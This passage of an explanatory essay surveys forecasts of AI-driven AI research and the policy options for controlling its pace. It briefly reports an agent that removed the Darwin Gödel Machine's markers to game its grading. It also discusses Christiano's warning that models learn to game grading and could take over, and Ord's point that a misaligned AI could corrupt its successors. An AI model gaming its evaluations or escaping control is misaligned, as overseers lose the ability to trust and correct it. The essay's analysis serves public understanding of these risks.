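Seventeen participants raised the fear that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, which the study calls adaptation lag. A researcher can have this fear and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, because regulators and safety researchers could fall behind even if progress became only a few times faster. The sample doesn't show how common these opinions are, because the interviewers sought out people who had published on the subject and asked participants to recommend others.

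In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

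When they supposed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. So the superforecasters mainly doubted that AI would become that good at research. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even if it did. METR's later finding about Anthropic doesn't show who was right, because it compares the company's pace with that of a more recent and probably faster period.

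Jack Clark of Anthropic is more confident. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance of an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" existing by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He puts the chance at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and a company with such a system could still insist on checking its designs and deciding whether to build them.

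The best-known detailed forecast is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75%, which would move the period to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. But they also expect compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay these events unless AI's own contribution made up the difference.

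Their personal forecasts have changed a good deal. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, mostly because of improvements to the model rather than new evidence. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that a few months later Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates moved slightly earlier again later in 2026. Since rebuilding the model changed the forecast by several years, the evidence evidently leaves a lot of room for judgement.

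Others expect much slower progress. According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, whose estimates for chess engines and other fields appeared earlier, has argued publicly that transformative AI is decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted that April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence arriving before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

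To meet that survey's definition, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. AI could take over AI research long before it met that standard in law, teaching and management, so the 2050 date doesn't directly contradict Clark's.

Some sceptics focus more on the limits of self-improvement than on its timing. Chollet expects any run of it to level off, and Ord doubts that the improvement cycle can keep getting shorter. If either is right, machines could still overtake their designers before progress slows.

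### How far to trust the forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. The AI 2027 scenario was among the most accurate forecasts, and events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

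Some forecasts of AI progress were off by decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

A year later, experts were still underestimating how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

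It therefore makes sense to move experts' and superforecasters' dates for new abilities earlier, and company leaders' dates later. If Todd's rule for leaders also holds over longer periods, Clark's date of the end of 2028 becomes a range from then until early 2034. This adjustment is crude, partly because Clark gave a probability, not a deadline.

But anyone who always predicts fast progress will look like a good forecaster after 18 months of it. The outcomes of the scored questions were also correlated, so getting ten of them right is much weaker evidence of skill than getting ten independent questions right. According to Epoch AI, in an earlier survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results no better than people who expected it later.

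Most of the forecasts that Todd scored were about benchmarks and revenue. The cautious forecasters have done well on wider effects, since most expected little change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been little. Nobody can yet score a forecast about losing control of AI.

Experts and superforecasters disagree most about those wider effects. METR's pilot covered four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had become ten times as fast. The superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks is a reason to doubt their dates for new abilities, but it is little evidence that they are wrong about these events.

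### Lovelock's peace and two warnings

Lovelock accepted that people would lose control, but he expected this to happen peacefully because cyborgs would need the living world to keep the planet cool. His argument is about beings that have already taken over, and he said little about how they would do so or what their makers might have trained them to want.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as reported in Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agent that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers gamed its grading on a small scale. That experiment supports his concern about training better than his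 warning of a takeover, which would require much more, including a model that can act on a large scale without anyone stopping it.

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement "might be extremely dangerous", for four reasons:

1. It would probably speed up AI's abilities more than it sped up safety research, deliberation within companies or society's response.
2. A single AI with goals its makers didn't intend could deliberately corrupt every later system.
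3. Each new model would be a bigger jump, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.
4. The leader would pull further ahead of its rivals, which makes it likelier that one party ends up with all the power.

A six-month lead illustrates the last of these. If progress became ten times as fast for everyone, a rival six months behind would be behind by what used to be five years of progress.

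The first reason is less certain, because AI can speed up safety research too. Anthropic's agents did well on a safety problem with a clear score. But parliaments and boards of directors can't debate ten times as fast. Even if Lovelock's argument is right about the climate, it doesn't answer any of the four reasons, which concern the period when people are still trying to stay in charge.

### Whether designers could choose the pace

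For now, AI companies could slow down if they wanted to, because people approve the budgets, buy the chips and start the large training runs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His proposal includes capability checkpoints, which are levels of ability at which companies would pause or add safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to letting outside auditors work inside the companies.

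Lifland and others have proposed a cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, and a mandatory delay before they use a new model for AI research. The delay would directly lengthen the generation time. If a round of improvement takes four months and the rule adds two, a company completes two rounds a year instead of three. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes a limit on how much capabilities may rise each month, forced pauses, and bans on some methods.

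Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring speed, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from almost nothing to nearly threefold, depending on how it built the index. A company near the limit could probably choose a measure that showed it was complying. Researchers in the study by Field and colleagues made a similar complaint about red lines, which are thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. They said that defining a threshold more precisely makes it match the danger less closely. They were divided about red lines, but almost all of them favoured making companies disclose more.

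Competition is another difficulty. One professor in that study predicted that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". Each company might hand more decisions to machines to keep up with the rest, and designers could give up control without any machine taking it from them. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground, which is why Amodei addressed the whole industry and some lawmakers want binding rules.

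The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of early December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it immediately, those measures would begin in mid-2028, about when Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate coding and half a year before the end of Clark's forecast.
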